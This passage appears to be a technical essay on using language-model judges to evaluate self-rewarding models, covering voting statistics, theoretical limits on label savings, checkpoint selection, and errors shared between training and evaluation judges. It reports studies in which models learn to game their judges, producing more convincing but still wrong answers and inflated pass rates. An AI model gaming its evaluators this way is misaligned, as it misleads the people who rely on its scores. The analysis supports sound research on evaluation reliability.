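### Individual raters and the majority

"Human judgement" can mean the judgement of one person or of many people together, and a model can plausibly do better than one person. Raters get tired, skim and misread. If each rater picks the better answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. A model trained on thousands of choices can learn what the raters have in common without learning their individual mistakes, so it could judge better than any one of them.

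AlpacaEval's annotator data support this reply, since the GPT-4 judge matched the human majority slightly more often than a single person did. AlpacaEval's documentation also separates random disagreement, which it calls "variance", from systematic disagreement, which it calls "bias". Variance is how often a single verdict differs from the majority of repeated verdicts, which for people come from other people. Bias is how often the judge's most common verdict differs from the most common human one. People have a variance of 34.3% and, by definition, no bias. The GPT-4 judge has a variance of 14.6% and a bias of 28.4%.

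GPT-4's small lead over a single person thus comes from its consistency. Most of its remaining disagreement with the majority is systematic, so asking it the same question several times would do little to reduce it. The documentation warns that the bias figure is probably too high, because four votes per example give only a rough idea of what people usually prefer.

Averaging removes only the mistakes that raters make independently. Suppose a well-written falsehood persuades most people, so that each rater has only a 30% chance of choosing the correct answer. A majority vote of three raters will then be right 22% of the time and a vote of eleven 8%, so adding raters makes the verdict wrong more often. Averaging can help a model surpass the individual rater, but it does so by bringing the model closer to the majority, whose accuracy is the upper limit in the 100-prompt example.

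Consistency among AI judges can also be mistaken for closeness to the human consensus. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three language models grade legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another more than the people did (agreement coefficients of 0.41 and 0.09), but each model's grades correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). The correlation is weak partly because three people who agree so little provide an unstable consensus. Even so, every model and every person ranked the three experimental settings in the same order.

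### Recognizing a better answer

People can often recognize a better answer than they could write, and RLHF relies on this ability. Yuan and colleagues contrast their method with SPIN, which always treats a human-written answer as the winner and the model's answer as the loser. SPIN's developers acknowledge that it stops helping once the model writes as well as people do. Training on judgements does not have this limit, because the judge can favour an answer that nobody involved could have written.

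This reply rules out one version of the ceiling. A model can exceed human performance at writing answers while learning only from human-level judgement, and a human-level judge can detect the improvement as long as it can tell which answer is better. The no-human-ceiling claim in Yuan and colleagues' conclusion is stronger, because it concerns improvement beyond human preferences themselves.

How much easier judging is than doing also varies by task. A judge comparing two proofs can at least follow the steps, but choosing between two labels for an email requires classifying the email, so judging is about as hard as the original task. *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026) asked three language models which of two labels for an email was more accurate. Two of the three changed their verdicts when the labels swapped places. Where at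 least one label was correct, the judges' choices did not closely match the truth.

Training can reduce the advantage too. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) cites another 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues, which found that training a model with human feedback can make human evaluators more likely to accept its wrong answers. In learning to satisfy its readers, the model may make its mistakes harder to notice.

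### Human graders have the same ceiling

In the 100-prompt example, all three scores would stay the same if the readers, rather than a language model, graded the answers. Yuan and colleagues' small human evaluation has the same limit, so it can support the claim that later versions improved, but not that they improved past human judgement.

This is a fair defence of GPT-4, but it shifts the objection to the use of human preference as the standard, which creates the ceiling whether or not the judge went through RLHF. A base model that had never seen a preference label would have the same ceiling if researchers chose it for its agreement with people. But a preference-trained judge could help to get past the ceiling if it compared answers with known solutions.

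### What a weaker judge can contribute

Some outside source of truth is therefore necessary, and true labels are expensive. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much evaluators can save by collecting a few true labels and leaving the rest to a judge.

In their set-up, each of the tested model's answers has a true score $s$, which is 1 if the answer is right (or better than an opponent's) and 0 otherwise. The judge supplies a cheap substitute $\tilde{s}$, also 0 or 1. The model's true average score is $b = P(s=1)$, and $a = P(\tilde{s}=s)$ is how often the judge's score matches the true one.

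Relying on $\tilde{s}$ alone can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two models are right wherever the judge is right. The first model gets 85 correct and the second gets 95. When they are graded against the judge's answers, each model loses a point for every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong. The first model therefore scores 95, because it matches the judge on the 80 questions they both get right and the 15 they both get wrong. The second scores only 85, because it shares just 5 of the judge's mistakes.

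An agreement rate gives little protection against this. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with agreement $a$ can overrate or underrate a model by as much as $1-a$. With 80% agreement, two models' scores could be wrong by 20 points in opposite directions, so only a true gap of more than 40 points would guarantee the right order. Rankings are at risk when the judge's errors depend on the model being tested. In one experiment, a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random preserved the ranking of models on MMLU almost perfectly. When Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, judged the ten leading models on the same test, the ranking changed substantially.

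True labels can correct the judge's bias. The standard method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average verdict on a large sample of $N$ answers and adds the average error found on a small sample of $n$ answers with true labels:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\big)$$

Suppose the judge gives a model 60% overall, but gives it 62% on a labelled sample where the true score is 52%. The judge overestimates by 10 points on that sample, so the corrected estimate is 50%. This estimate is right on average, but the small sample limits the precision of the correction. A refined version adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the true labels alone.

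Dorner and colleagues measure the benefit by a factor $\tau$. A value of 1.5 means that the judge's verdicts improve precision as much as having 50% more true labels would. They first prove that no unbiased method can exceed

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $s$ and $\tilde{s}$. Their main theorem then says that

$$0.5 \le a \le b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho^2 \le 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau_{\max} \le 2$$

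If the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, its verdicts can at most halve the number of true labels researchers need, however many verdicts they collect.

The proof holds $a$ and $b$ fixed and varies how the judge's errors divide between good and bad answers. The correlation turns out to be highest at one of two extremes. If the judge passes every bad answer, $\rho^2$ is at most 1/9. If it passes none, the best case is a model exactly as accurate as the judge, for which

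$$\rho^2 = \frac{2a-1}{2a}, \qquad \tau_{\max} = 2a$$

If both are 80% accurate, the factor is 1.6, so a test that needed 1,000 true labels would still need 625. The factor approaches 2 only as both accuracies near 100%.

If a model and its judge are both 95% accurate, the model gives five bad answers in 100 and the judge misjudges five. Even if the judge catches all five bad answers, it also flags five good ones, so half of its ten warnings are wrong. This limits the saving, because researchers need to count the model's errors.

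In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the factor mostly stayed below the limit of 2. On MMLU, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with expert votes as the truth and GPT-4 as the judge, it approached but did not reach 2 for some models. A model that is right everywhere the judge is right, as in the yes-or-no example, allows a factor of only 1.125.

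### Exceptions and later replies

The theorem covers unbiased estimates from randomly sampled answers with scores of 0 or 1. For prediction-powered inference, Dorner and colleagues extend the factor-of-2 limit to judges that give probabilities. The limit rises when the judge makes fewer errors than the tested model. A judge that makes half as many errors could be worth as much as having up to four times as many labels. If checking an answer is much easier than producing one, even a judge of modest ability may be accurate enough to raise the limit.

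It is less clear whether the condition holds for $M_3$, because its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was only about 20%. But swapping the labels for wins and losses doesn't change the correlation, so the limit also applies to a model whose loss rate is at least as high as the judge's accuracy. The limit therefore applies to $M_3$ if it really lost about 80% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 judged less than 80% of them correctly. This is plausible, because GPT-4 agreed with people 69.2% of the time on other pairs.

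The theorem does not specify what counts as a true label. In the MT-Bench experiment, human experts supplied the true labels, so the result shows how many human votes GPT-4 can replace. To test improvement beyond human judgement, researchers would need true labels from another source, and a judge with human-level accuracy could at most halve the number needed. Dorner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to crowdworkers. If the workers' majority vote is less accurate than the tested model, their votes are also a poor substitute for true labels.

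Two later papers report results that look more favourable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge can give more precise estimates than human grading alone, especially when the true score is near 50%. This is compatible with the theorem, because near that score a judge that is right more than 50% of the time has an accuracy above the model's score, so the factor of 2 no longer applies. The paper also measures its judges' accuracy against human preferences, which it treats as the truth.

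*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) calibrated a cheap judge against trusted labels on 5% of the data. The calibrated judge ordered pairs among five systems correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost. This result concerns the cost of ranking systems, and ranking may require less precision than estimating each system's score. None of the confidence intervals computed from the judge's uncalibrated scores contained the true value.

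Other methods use assumptions about the judge in place of some labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the rates at which a judge accepts good and bad answers in its estimate. Researchers who reliably knew these rates from another source could achieve more than the theorem allows, since the theorem assumes that they must learn the rates from the sample. But the rates would have to hold for the new model, and an improved model may make different kinds of mistakes.

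### When the judge's errors change between versions

Li tested whether those rates stay the same when developers update a system. The main data came from 35 coding agents that had tried to fix the same 250 software problems, including 20 pairs of successive versions. Each project's tests showed whether a fix worked, and three language models judged the fixes without running the code. For all three judges, error rates depended on which agent had written the fix, even on the same task with the same test result. In eight of the 60 combinations of a judge and a pair of versions, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the tests could not establish.

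The judges also accepted more failed fixes from more capable agents. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent system, the rank correlation between an agent's capability and the judges' false acceptances averaged 0.94. The agents differed in their underlying models and settings and had not trained on a judge's grades, so the result applies only loosely to self-rewarding models. The tests can also be wrong about whether a fix works, and a human review of the fixes is pending.

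Correcting a judge's scores with error rates measured on the previous version can make them less accurate. Suppose the judge accepted 90% of the old version's good answers and 30% of its bad ones, and 55% of the old answers were good. The judge then accepted 63% overall. The new version's mistakes are more convincing, so the judge accepts 40% of its bad answers and 66% of its answers overall. With the old rates, the corrected score is $(66-30)/(90-30)$, or 60%, an apparent gain of 5 points. With the new rates, it is $(66-40)/(90-40)$, or 52%, a loss of 3 points. In Li's coding data, reusing the old version's rates raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

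New labels for both versions avoid this problem, but a judge then saves even less than it does for a single score. Two versions usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so the difference between them depends on the few tasks where they diverge. If both versions' results are equally variable, and the judge's errors average out for each version, Li shows that

$$\tau_{\text{difference}} - 1 = (\tau_{\text{single}} - 1)\,\frac{1-r}{1-r_\varepsilon}$$

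where $r$ is the correlation between the two versions' true results and $r_\varepsilon$ the correlation between the judge's errors on them. With $r = 0.7$ and $r_\varepsilon = 0.2$, a judge worth 60% more labels for one version's score would be worth only 22.5% more for the difference. In the coding data, with 80 labelled tasks, the judge made the confidence interval for the difference just 5% narrower, about as much as nine extra labelled tasks would have done.

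## How the judge influences the model through checkpoint and method selection

Yuan and colleagues used a judge during training as well as in evaluation, so it could affect the models themselves and not just how their improvement was reported. Every 200 steps they saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights at that point. Claude 2, a chat model that Anthropic had trained on preference feedback, then compared the checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. The researchers used these comparisons for early stopping, which normally means ending training once a newer checkpoint no longer beats an older one. The final weights therefore depend partly on Claude 2's verdicts. The choice of checkpoint for $M_2$ also affected $M_3$, because $M_2$ wrote and graded the answers used to train $M_3$.

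GPT-4 produced the published scores on prompts other than the validation prompts, but validation and testing were only partly separate. Both judges used AlpacaEval's comparison prompt, and the validation prompts came from sources similar to those of the 256 prompts on which GPT-4 compared the versions directly.

### How much a choice of checkpoint can pass on

Claude 2's verdicts could affect the weights only by determining which checkpoint the researchers kept. A choice among $k$ checkpoints carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, which is 1 bit for two checkpoints and 3.3 bits for ten. The paper doesn't give the number of checkpoints, but the training details suggest there were few. At 16 pairs per step, one pass over the first round's 3,964 pairs takes about 250 steps, and one pass over the second round's 6,942 takes about 430. Even three passes over each set would have produced only three checkpoints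 in the first round and six in the second, for 18 possible combinations, or 4.2 bits.

The model's own grades could influence the result far more. For each prompt, they determined the winner and loser among four answers, which allows 12 outcomes, or up to 3.6 bits. Over all 10,906 pairs, the upper limit is about 39,000 bits.

A few bits can still matter, as the choice between two grading instructions showed, so it helps to estimate the effect in points of win rate as well. If the true win rate is near 50%, the standard error over 253 comparisons is

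$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{253}} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

If ten equally good checkpoints each faced the same opponent, the highest score would be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, making the winner look 4.8 points better than it is. With two checkpoints, the average overestimate would be 1.8 points.

This is a simplified model of what Yuan and colleagues did. They compared each checkpoint with its predecessor, so the checkpoints had no common opponent. If they stopped at the first checkpoint that lost, they would also rarely have reached the tenth of ten equally good ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) analyses a rule closer to theirs, in which a candidate replaces the current version if it scores better. A candidate that is truly one standard error worse than the current version has a 16% chance of winning. When it wins,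 its score overstates its quality by 1.53 standard errors on average. With 253 prompts, a checkpoint that won despite being 3.1 points worse than its predecessor would appear, on average, about 1.7 points better.

### Chance gains and shared bias

A gain that comes from luck on the validation prompts disappears on new prompts. A gain that comes from a bias remains if the final judge has the same bias. Suppose checkpoints vary in real quality with standard deviation $\sigma_q$, in some feature that both judges overrate with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and in luck with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If the three are independent and normally distributed, choosing the highest score yields an average gain from each source of

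$$\text{gain}_i = \kappa_k \, \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where $i$ is the source and $\kappa_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal values, 1.54 for ten checkpoints and 0.56 for two.

If quality and bias each vary by 3 points, alongside the 3.1 points of luck, the best-scoring of ten checkpoints appears 8.1 points better than the average one. Of this lead, 2.6 points come from better answers, 2.6 from shared bias and 2.9 from luck. On new prompts the luck disappears and 5.2 points remain, half of them from shared bias. With only two checkpoints to choose from, each source contributes about one point.

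The 3-point figures are invented because nobody has published Claude 2's and GPT-4's scores for all the checkpoints. But shared bias could explain most of the 10.5-point rise from $M_1$ to $M_3$ only if it varied far more between checkpoints than this, or if the researchers had many more checkpoints than the training details suggest.

Differences in answer length could make the effect larger than random variation would. Answers grew with each version of the model, so later checkpoints within a round probably gave longer answers too. If Claude 2 overrated length, the newer checkpoint would tend to win, training would continue, and GPT-4 would later rate the longer answers more highly. But Claude 2 could only have let this growth continue, because answers would not have grown unless the model's own grades favoured longer ones.

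### Prompts, settings and methods

The same arithmetic applies whenever researchers try several options and keep the one with the best score. For example, four learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and ten checkpoints make 120 combinations. Choosing one of them passes at most 6.9 bits from the judge to the model. With 253 comparisons each, the best of 120 equally good models would look about 8 points better than it is by chance, which is only about 3 points more than the chance gain from choosing among ten.

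Hu and Tang measured how much prompts can appear to improve by chance when they are selected by score. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for two text-classification tasks and a set of mathematics problems, producing four rewrites per generation. Hu and Tang kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instructions on a selection set, which they reused in every generation. They also scored the instructions on 600 held-out questions. With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score on that set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, about as many as Claude 2's validation prompts, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Every question had a known answer, so no judge's bias contributed to the gap.

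Selection can also improve held-out performance. On one classification task, enlarging the selection set from 16 to 256 questions raised the smaller model's held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On another task, loops with 16 selection questions ended slightly worse than they began, although their selection scores rose by 12.5 points.

A biased judge can produce a much larger false gain, and testing on new prompts won't expose it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimizer that raised a system's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording the judge was sensitive to, without providing the precision the judge was supposed to reward. Nothing in the history of earlier changes had indicated this weakness. Repeated selection found it because copying the wording was easier than improving the answers. Choosing among a few checkpoints gives much less opportunity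 to exploit a judge's bias than a long search for high scores.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* compares three widths for the score bands that limit answer length in the last round of ordinary self-rewarding training. The length-controlled win rate differed by only about one point among them, so choosing the width by GPT-4's scores would have contributed little to the overall gain of ten points. For the meta-rewarding model, the paper reports win rates only for the width it adopted and answer lengths alone for the other three, which suggests that the researchers chose the width by answer length.

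Researchers also choose which method to develop further. Yuan and colleagues tried fine-tuning on only the top-scoring answers as an alternative to DPO. This did not beat the baseline in head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4, even after they adjusted the weight of those answers, and the paper describes it in an appendix. GPT-4's verdicts could therefore influence the choice of training method even though GPT-4 never labelled a training pair.

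Selection continues after a project ends, because a method that raises AlpacaEval scores is more likely to become a paper and a baseline for later work. If 20 teams tested useless methods on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, each with a true win rate of 50%, the best would appear 3.3 points better by chance. Later teams can catch such a fluke by repeating the experiment on new prompts, but if they all use GPT-4 as the judge, they won't catch a result that comes from GPT-4's own preferences. The methods that remain in use will increasingly be ones GPT-4 favors.

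### Selection practices in recent papers

There seems to be no published count of how many self-improvement papers select models with the same judge whose scores they report. The closest evidence is an audit of 41 papers on self-improving agents by Arce (2026), cited by Hu and Tang. According to its title, most of the papers "fail two or more evaluation traps". Those traps include more than selection by the reported judge, and agents often improve by changing their prompts or tools rather than their weights. Practice varies among individual papers.

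The clearest case of selection by the reported judge comes from reinforcement learning with an external reward model, not from self-rewarding training. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports AlpacaEval results for the step-150 checkpoint, explaining that later checkpoints scored lower. The length-controlled win rate rose from 59.4% before training to 80.9%, a gain too large to come from picking the luckiest of a few checkpoints on 805 prompts. The paper also cites this result as evidence that higher reward carries over to an outside benchmark. But between steps 150 and 450, the reward rose from 51 to 70 while the AlpacaEval score fell, so that conclusion holds only up to step 150, the checkpoint selected using the benchmark judge's scores.

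*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o as the judge on all three of its main benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it reports a win rate of 29.44% for its own method and 19.69% for the best iteration of ordinary self-rewarding training. Using the baseline's best iteration makes the comparison stricter for the new method. It also makes 19.69% a slightly optimistic estimate of the baseline's performance, because the figure is the highest of several GPT-4o scores.

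Other papers select models without using the judge whose results they report. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) selects learning rates, values of $\beta$ and checkpoints by their reward on validation prompts, then reports the chosen models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. This removes GPT-4's influence on the selection, though the reward model may share some of its preferences. *PragReST* (2026), a self-improvement method for understanding implied meaning, selects checkpoints with the same judge that supplies the training reward, a base model of the same size as the one being trained. It uses new model-written questions that don't appear in the training data or test benchmarks. This avoids outside judges, but it can't correct the training judge's mistakes because the same judge selects the checkpoint.

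### A strong judge as the training signal

Using a strong judge to choose a checkpoint is very different from training on its verdicts. If GPT-4 had picked the winner and loser for each of Yuan and colleagues' prompts, its verdicts could have carried up to 39,000 bits of information into the weights, the same maximum as the model's own grades.

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several base models on 10% of ShareGPT, a set of user prompts with answers from GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on the other 90% of the prompts, with GPT-4 or Claude choosing the better answer in each pair. The model that chose the answers also judged the trained models on AlpacaEval, using the same prompt template to compare their answers with those from an older version of GPT-3. The researchers matched the judges to keep the preferences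 used in training as close as possible to those used in evaluation.

Win rates often rose by more than 10 points, although Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, without preference pairs, worked as well or better for every base model. When the initial fine-tuning also used GPT-4's answers, adding GPT-4's feedback helped little or not at all. Sharma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from initially fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers.

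They suggest one reason using an artificial problem in which a model chooses among 100 actions. The model's own choices rank around the 40th percentile and a teacher's around the 80th. Feedback on pairs of the model's choices improves it, but those pairs contain too few excellent actions for it to catch up with a model that imitates the teacher. Checkpoint selection is even more limited, because a judge can pick only from a handful of models that training has already produced.

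Training on a strong judge's preferences doesn't guarantee a high score from a similar judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences scored low on AlpacaEval 2. The model's answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained with a simple rule based on model size, and according to the paper, AlpacaEval's length correction probably lowered the first model's score.

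### Which claims selection weakens

The claim of no new labels remains true when Claude 2 is used for early stopping, because nobody labelled anything for that step. Fu and colleagues' stronger phrase, "without external feedback", would be wrong for such a run, because another company's model helped decide when training ended.

Selection gives the model only a few bits of information, but it is a more serious problem for the no-human-ceiling claim than that small amount suggests. If a checkpoint's answers improved in ways that Claude 2 could not recognize, they might lose to the previous checkpoint's answers, and that one bit would be enough to stop training. There is no sign that this limit affected $M_3$, whose answers still usually lost to GPT-4 Turbo's. But a method meant to surpass human judgement would need a stopping rule that doesn't depend on a judge trained to reproduce human judgement,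 such as a number of steps fixed in advance.

The more closely the judge used to select a checkpoint or method resembles the judge used to report the score, the less the score can count as independent confirmation. This problem is probably small in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, because the judges came from different companies, the test prompts were new and there were few checkpoints. It is greater when researchers choose a checkpoint by the same benchmark score they publish, because that score is no longer a separate test of the choice. When the same model labels the training pairs and grades the result, as in Sharma and colleagues' study, both steps have the same errors, so the score provides no independent confirmation.

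## Errors shared by the training judge and the evaluation judge

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 labelled no training pairs, and Claude 2's verdicts could add only a few bits of information to the weights. GPT-4's scores could still repeat the training judge's mistakes, because two judges can overrate the same answers even if neither influences the other. The claim that GPT-4's scores are independent confirmation therefore depends on how many errors the two judges share.

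### Quality, shared error and separate error

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, treat a judge's score as the true quality of an answer plus the judge's bias. With two judges, the bias divides into a part they share and a part peculiar to each. For an answer $y$, the training judge's score $s_T$ and the evaluation judge's score $s_E$ are then

$$s_T(y) = q(y) + c(y) + u(y), \qquad s_E(y) = q(y) + c(y) + v(y)$$

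where $q$ is quality, $c$ is the shared error, and $u$ and $v$ are the judges' separate errors.

Training moves the model towards answers with a high $s_T$, whichever component makes it high. As in the choice among checkpoints, each independent component contributes to the rise in $s_T$ in proportion to its variance. The evaluation judge's separate error $v$ doesn't affect training, so on average it doesn't change. The table gives the results when the components that vary have equal variances and each adds one point.

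| What varies between answers | Training judge's score | Quality | Shared error | Evaluation judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and the training judge's separate error | +2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Shared error and the training judge's separate error | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Only the training judge's separate error | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | +3 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

When answers vary in the error both judges share but not in quality, the evaluation judge's score rises by one point even though the answers get no better. A real one-point improvement would raise the score by the same amount. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point rise means the evaluation judge would prefer the new answers to the old ones 73% of the time. Evaluating with a second judge reveals only the training judge's errors that the second judge does not share.

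The same model gives the probabilities in the definition of unrelated errors. Suppose shared error makes up half the variance of each judge's total error in a comparison, and the better answer leads by one standard deviation of that total error. Each judge then picks the worse answer 16% of the time, but when the training judge picks it, the evaluation judge also does so 39% of the time.

Agreement between the training judge and the evaluation judge cannot reveal the errors they share, because they also agree when both are right. Measuring those errors requires answers of known quality, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

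### Where shared errors could come from

At least four things could make two judges err together.

| Source | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar human preference data | Raters for both models rewarded a confident tone | Labels from people with different tastes or instructions |
| Common pretraining text | The same misconception appears many times in both models' text | Different pretraining text |
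| Training on each other's outputs | One model imitates the other's style, which the other also favours as a judge | Keeping each model's outputs out of the other's training data |
| Difficulty of telling plausible answers from correct ones | A wrong solution has no obvious flaw | A known answer or a test to compare it with |

Of the possible causes of shared errors, only similar preference data counts as hidden human feedback. A plausible mistake, for instance, could fool even a judge that was never trained on preference labels. Imitation is a mixed case, because a model that copies GPT-4's answers may pick up habits that OpenAI's raters encouraged, along with everything else GPT-4 learned.

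### Self-play against one judge, checked by others

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (separate from the study by Zhou, Guo and colleagues), Zhou (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts about questions with known answers. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and the models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without seeing the correct solution. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A hidden check compared the final answers with the known ones but did not affect training.

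Zhou also suppressed the model's reasoning by requiring a terse answer format, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers to study. On the 1,319 test questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate with its own judge rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs. Its accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20.

The judge could have become more lenient, or the wrong answers could have become more convincing. To find out which, Zhou kept the original judge frozen and had it assess answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had become more convincing. The newly convincing ones were neatly structured but arithmetically wrong, and they were shorter on average, which rules out a preference for length. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose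 slightly and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly moved, so the inflated pass rate came from rewarding the judge's approval.

Judges not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The panel in the last row combines Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, and accepts an answer only if all three accept it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
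| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Three-family panel | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These figures come from the most conservative of the three runs. Averaged over all three, the panel's rate rose from 44% to 65%.

The rises in acceptance rate roughly measure how much error the judges share. The training judge's rate rose by 25.5 points, and the rates of the two larger Qwen judges rose by 24.8 and 19.7. Gemma's rose by 15.4 points and Llama's by 8.8. Gemma's rate had little room to rise, so its figure may understate the error it shares with Qwen. Most of the inflation also appeared in the larger Qwen judges, and a smaller but substantial part appeared in other companies' models. If GPT-4 shared errors with a self-rewarding Llama model in the same way, a rising score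 from GPT-4 would be weak evidence of improvement.

The panel passed 55% of wrong answers after self-play, up from 44% before. Each of its three judges accepted so many wrong answers on its own that, even if their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 47% of them (about 497 answers, compared with the 581 they did accept). Most of the panel's failures therefore come from the leniency of the individual judges, and the correlation between their errors adds a modest amount. Training against one judge also made the others more lenient, which is stronger evidence of shared error.

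When the panel was used as the training judge, the model learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that they unanimously accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was outside the panel but from the same family as one of its members, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%. Accuracy did not change, so the rising score from this held-out judge would have wrongly suggested progress.

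### How far the self-play result extends

The gap between pass rate and accuracy has an upper limit. If $A$ is accuracy, $F$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $M$ the share of correct answers it rejects, then

$$\text{pass rate} - A = (1-A)F - AM \le 1-A$$

Only wrong answers can inflate the judge's pass rate, so the pass rate cannot exceed accuracy by much when the model is usually right. With reasoning suppressed, accuracy was 0.209, so the gap could be at most 0.791, and the observed gap was 0.735. When the model wrote out its reasoning, accuracy was 0.836 and the gap was 0.086. On TruthfulQA, where accuracy was 0.893, the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were correct.

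The limit follows from arithmetic and does not mean the judge gets better on easier tasks. After self-play, the judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers with the reasoning written out. Accuracy on AlpacaEval is unknown, so nobody can say how large such a gap could be there.

Zhou also found shared errors without suppressing reasoning or training a model. Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs in its usual way, and hidden tests showed which ones worked. All three judges accepted the same 16% of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. But two of the judges were Qwen models, so this result is weaker evidence about judges from different companies than the GSM8K result is.

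When the self-play experiment was repeated with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose in three of five runs and stayed about the same in the other two. Accuracy did not change in any run. Zhou had Qwen3-4B reassess the answers from two of the inflated runs, and it accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong ones, up from 35%. In a run without inflation, its acceptance of wrong answers fell slightly. Qwen therefore shared the error that the Gemma model learned to exploit. Gemma's answers grew longer in the inflated runs, unlike the Qwen model's, so length may have contributed.

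All these models are small by current standards, and Zhou limited the main GSM8K judges to 256 tokens per verdict, which left them little room to check a solution. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the test problems itself and accepted only about 1% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. So the shared error depended heavily on how the judges worked. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the best of 16 programs, it passed the chosen programs at a rate 11 points below their true pass rate with a strict prompt and 72 points above it with a lenient one.

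The study is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and its main experiments concern school mathematics. It shows that judges from different companies can share enough error to confirm an improvement that did not happen. It does not estimate the shared error in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, which used a different judge, GPT-4, for a different task, comparing two pieces of advice.

### Judges related to a model's teacher

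Zhou's models learned from a judge's verdicts. Models also learn by imitating another model's answers, and a model related to the imitated one may later judge the result. To study this, Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They used each set of answers to fine-tune separate copies of the pretrained models Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B. The same three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

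Suppose a student wins $a$ percent of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge, and $b$ percent when the other student's teacher is. The leakage score is

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

averaged over the two students. If each student wins 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other, the score is 24%.

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6% over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers.

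| Relationship between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same model family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same model family, different series | 2.8% |

Choosing a different model from the same company reduced the leakage, and choosing one from a more distant series nearly removed it. The leakage also grew with the proportion of the teacher's answers in the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

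The score also depended on the training method, falling from 23.6% when the student imitated the teacher's answers to 5.2% when DPO trained it on the teacher's choices between its own answers. This is consistent with imitation passing on the teacher's habits and DPO selecting among habits the student already has. Yuan and colleagues' models trained on their own answers after the first fine-tuning, so leakage from GPT-4 by imitation should matter little for them. It matters more for a self-rewarding model that starts from an instruct model fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers.

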